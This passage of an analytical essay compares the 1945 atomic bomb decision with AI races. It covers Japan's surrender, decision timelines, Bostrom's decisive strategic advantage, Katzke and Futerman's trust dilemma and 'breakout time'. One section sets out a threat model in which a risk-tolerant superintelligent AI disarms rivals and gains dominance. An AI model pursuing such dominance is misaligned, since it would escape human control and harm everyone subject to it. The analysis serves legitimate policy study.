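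Sadao Asada and Richard Frank argue that the bomb, more than the Soviet declaration of war, led Japan to surrender. Asada emphasizes that the emperor told Togo on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration, that Japan could not go on fighting against such a weapon. He also thinks the bomb made surrender easier for the army, which could blame defeat on enemy science. Frank points to the army's strategy of inflicting terrible losses on an invasion force. An enemy with atomic bombs might never need to invade, so the strategy no longer made sense.

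The emperor's remark to Togo is good evidence that Hiroshima had moved him, but Japan made no offer until after the Soviet attack. The emperor's public statements don't settle the matter either, because he mentioned the bomb when he announced the surrender to the nation and Soviet entry when he addressed the armed forces two days later. Wellerstein, answering a reader who raised Wilson's argument, did not see how anyone could separate the effect of the bomb from that of the Soviet attack. But he thinks the second bomb had no discernible effect on the decision to surrender, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The atomic bombing of Nagasaki*.

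American officials could not have known any of this in July. Walker found nobody in Washington who claimed that a Soviet invasion would be enough by itself, though he thought officials might have underestimated its effect. The answer therefore does little to explain why they used the bomb, but it affects what their speed achieved. If Hasegawa is right, holding the bomb back until after the promised Soviet entry on 15 August might have prolonged the war by only a week or two. If Frank and Asada are right, a delay would probably have prolonged the war by about the length of the delay.

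### How long the decision took

Each reading implies a different starting date for the decision, and so a different speed. The intervals below are calculated from those dates, not taken from the historians.

| Reading | Who decided | When | Time to Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson | Truman, on Stimson's advice | 2 July, or Japan's refusal on 28 July | 35 or 9 days |
| Groves | The government, as it spent more | From 1942 | Nearly three years from September 1942 |
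| Alperovitz | Truman and Byrnes | May to July | 77 days from Davies's diary entry |
| Bernstein | Roosevelt's government, by assumption | Before 12 April | More than 116 days |
| Walker | Truman, without deliberation | Once the bomb was ready | 5 days |
| Malloy | Stimson and his colleagues | 28 to 31 May | 67 to 70 days |
| Wellerstein | Many officials, then Stimson and Marshall | By 25 July | 12 days from the strike order |

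Historians' estimates of how long the government took to commit to using the bomb range from five days to almost three years, although they largely agree on what happened on which date. Walker's five days and Bernstein's 116 or more do not really conflict, because Bernstein counts from an assumption and Walker from the weapon that officials were waiting for.

Only Stimson's version counts the days from Japan's answer to the Potsdam Declaration. It is also the hardest version to reconcile with the strike order, so its figure of nine days is the least reliable in the table.

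If Wellerstein is right that Truman learned on 8 August that Hiroshima was a city, Truman took two days to forbid further atomic attacks without his approval. No earlier interval can be measured for him, because on this view he did not know until then what he was deciding.

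## 2014 to 2026: what writers on AI have taken from the case

Writers on AI have mostly used the atomic bomb to ask what a government would do with a technology that put it far ahead of every rival. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the book, defines it as an advantage "sufficient for complete world domination." Bostrom asked whether the holder would use it to form a singleton, a single authority able to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

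### A lead that was not pressed

Bostrom's historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* retells it, the United States could have used the monopoly in two ways. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported and the mathematician John von Neumann advocated. Or it could have bargained for a world authority. The government tried a version of the second in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear technology to a United Nations agency and removed the great powers' veto on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the other members could easily have outvoted him.

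Bostrom explains the restraint partly by how people and states make decisions. A state will rarely risk all its territory for a chance of more, conspirators must fear one another, and conquest by nuclear war would have killed an enormous number of people. He argues that a superintelligent AI might not be averse to risk and would have no fellow conspirators to fear. With a large enough technological lead, it might also disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

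Fear of a wider war helps explain American restraint over Berlin and in Korea, but so do Truman's revulsion at the bomb and his control over its release. An AI system or military unit with a standing authorization would be in the position of the 509th in early August 1945 rather than that of Truman in 1948.

Bostrom's example also starts after Japan's surrender. A few weeks earlier, the United States had used both of its finished bombs within days of their being ready. The monopoly years are therefore evidence of how one government behaved in peacetime, but only weak evidence that governments generally leave a large lead unused.

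### Was a four-year lead decisive?

Readers of Grace's guide disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world after 1945. JoshuaFox thought it might have done so by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly building more bombs. Lumifer replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, had good air defences, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe.

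In a later post about how abruptly nuclear weapons arrived, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that they took about four years to build and about four more to substantially overtake conventional explosives, at a time when the economy took about 20 years to double. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was decisive and that a two-year lead would not have been, and he asked readers to correct him.

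Several writers objected that the United States had few bombs, that its slow bombers were vulnerable to the new jet fighters, and that it did not know where the Soviet nuclear plants were. It also did not know that its monopoly would last only four years, and some American planners expected 10 or 20. One defender of Christiano's view answered that the arsenal was small because the government had chosen not to exploit its lead, and that with wartime production, a few successful raids on capitals and factories might have forced a surrender.

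The critics are right about the first years, when the United States had few bombs and few aircraft to carry them. The defender has a point about production, because Groves planned during the war to have more bombs by the end of 1945 than the country held in 1946. Ord reports estimates from shortly after the war of six uranium bombs and 10 to 12 implosion bombs a year, and adds that the government then chose to store its uranium instead of building more Little Boys. Even so, the United States had enough bombs and aircraft for a large attack for much less than the four years of its monopoly. Counting a lead from the first successful test therefore overstates how long its holder could have used it.

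Christiano also doubted that a small group could gain a decisive advantage through AI. In a contribution to Grace's guide, he wrote that new technologies usually spread, often because their inventors sell them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The case of the bomb is consistent with his view, since the Manhattan Project had the resources of a large state at war. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, the few people who built or controlled the bomb would have found it hard to do so themselves.

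### Ord on advice and sunk costs

Ord treats the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map. He warns that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote in 2022, that the new technologies are not weapons, and that companies may develop them. All three differences bear on timing, so they are good reasons not to expect a repeat of the 21 days between the Trinity test and Hiroshima.

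After Roosevelt confined policy to a small group in 1941, Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake, because the scientists did much of the best thinking on the subject while the politicians spent very little time on it. He would have asked the scientists for non-binding written advice, as the government later did with the research organization RAND.

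This criticism is fair for the years before May 1945, but the Interim Committee then consulted four scientists, who found no acceptable alternative to direct military use. Earlier advice might have given officials more options, but it is less clear that it would have delayed the attack.

Ord probably overstates how close two of the scientists' efforts came to succeeding:

- He writes that Niels Bohr convinced Roosevelt to bring in the Soviet Union and that Churchill then blocked the idea. Yet Roosevelt joined Churchill in rejecting Bohr's proposal at Hyde Park.
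- He writes that Szilard's petition failed because it went through Byrnes, the "soon-to-be secretary of state". Byrnes already held that office on 17 July, and the petition went up the Manhattan Project's own chain of command. Ord may be thinking of Szilard's visit to Byrnes in the spring.

Ord also attacks the argument that using the bomb would justify the money spent on it. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason to drop the bomb, and either a sunk cost fallacy (letting money already spent affect a choice about the future), vanity or an attempt to win votes. Groves feared future hearings, so his version of the argument was not quite a sunk cost fallacy. It was still a bad reason to kill people, and there is little evidence that it influenced Truman.

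The sums in AI are far larger than the Manhattan Project's. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, discusses whether capital markets can finance spending of up to $9 trillion over five years. But AI companies can satisfy their investors by selling a product, which the Manhattan Project could not do. The money therefore creates more pressure to release products early than to put AI to early military use.

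### Why a race might defeat itself

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that the United States must therefore win. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premise for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. They argue that a leader gains such an advantage only if military capability jumps very suddenly, as it did with nuclear weapons. If it rose gradually, rivals could catch up or interfere. The new system would also have to defeat the rivals' nuclear deterrent.

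Writers on AI have drawn from the case three dangers of a state project to gain dominance through AI. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. Progress fast enough to give one state dominance would leave little time to learn how to control the system. And the few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

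Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their numerical example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the two writers emphasize verification, since even modest confidence in the rival would make holding back the better choice.

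The Manhattan Project fits the first half of this argument better than the second. Fear of a German bomb started the race, but the United States kept working on its own bomb after Germany surrendered. Proof that a rival has no weapon removes the defensive reason for building one, though officials may have found other uses for it by then.

Other writers on AI expect deterrence to prevent a monopoly. On this view, a state that feared a rival's AI project could threaten to sabotage it by covertly degrading its models' training or by attacking its data centres. If every leading state faced such threats, none would dare seek dominance, much as mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack.

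The sabotage has a wartime precedent. Ord notes that the Allies repeatedly attacked Germany's only supply of heavy water, which its reactor programme needed. Nobody attacked the American plants, because Japan could not reach them and the Soviet Union, which knew about them from its spies, was an ally. The precedent also suggests one way deterrence could fail. A state that expected to be attacked only until its system was finished would have a reason to hurry the last stage and use the system early.

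### How writers have treated timing

Ferguson draws mainly on the arms race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. He also describes an AI pioneer who might have been the Oppenheimer of a modern Manhattan Project but sold out to Google and lost his autonomy. Oppenheimer is an odd example of autonomy, since he could neither order nor stop an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a study of the Baruch Plan by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe. These comparisons with the years after 1945 are about how rivals might control a technology, not how soon its first owner would use it.

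In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale addresses timing more directly with the idea of "breakout time", which is how long someone would have to control a superintelligence before gaining a decisive advantage. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could do it in a few hours, or the leaders of a coup in a few days. Breakout time differs from time to first use. In 1945 the United States used a bomb five days after it was finished, but the country had still not achieved world domination when its nuclear monopoly ended four years later.

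### Differences that would change the delay

Finishing, transporting and assembling Little Boy took up 16 of the 21 days between the Trinity test and the bombing of Hiroshima. The delay could be shorter for AI, because a developer can copy software almost at once, and SteveG, a reader of Grace's guide, expected that far more hardware than a new system needed would already exist. Easy copying also helps thieves. Ord estimates that even with security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Soviet spies got the design of the implosion bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. According to Katzke and Futerman, a rival that stole an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could close much of the gap at very little cost. A government might therefore hold a system back for fear that a rival would copy it, as Britain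 did with Window, its radar countermeasure.

By the time Little Boy was ready, the Army had trained crews, a list of target cities and a signed order. A government that acquired a powerful general-purpose AI system without such a plan would take longer to use it, because it would first have to decide what to do with it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread. An organization that already had targets and methods would take less time. A military cyber unit, for example, could give a better system to the people using the old one.

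Modern War Institute contrasts today's private AI developers with the Manhattan Project scientists, whom the state kept isolated. DuPont, Union Carbide and other companies also did much of the work on the bomb, but the Army owned the result and they could not sell it. A government that wants to use a company's AI system in war has to buy it, negotiate over it or seize it, and each of these probably takes longer than Handy's order did. Commercial use could come much sooner. Ferguson reports that on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to submit powerful models for government review 30 days before release. That is longer than the three weeks between Trinity and Hiroshima, but the review is voluntary. Whether AI is put to use faster or slower than the bomb therefore depends on whether "use" means a military operation or a sale to the public.

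The Trinity test left no doubt that the bomb worked. The Modern War Institute expects no such clear signal with superintelligence, and thinks governments may take time to accept that they or their rivals have it. Even after American aircraft collected radioactive samples from the first Soviet test in 1949, some senior officials did not believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether this ambiguous period before advanced AI arrives is more dangerous than the race itself.

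The lack of a signal could lengthen or shorten the delay. Leaders who insisted on proof would wait longer. But the United States dropped Little Boy without a full test, and officials who trusted their developers' forecasts in the same way could commit to an AI system before anyone had shown what it could do. If soldiers were already using each version as it improved, there might be no date from which to measure the delay.
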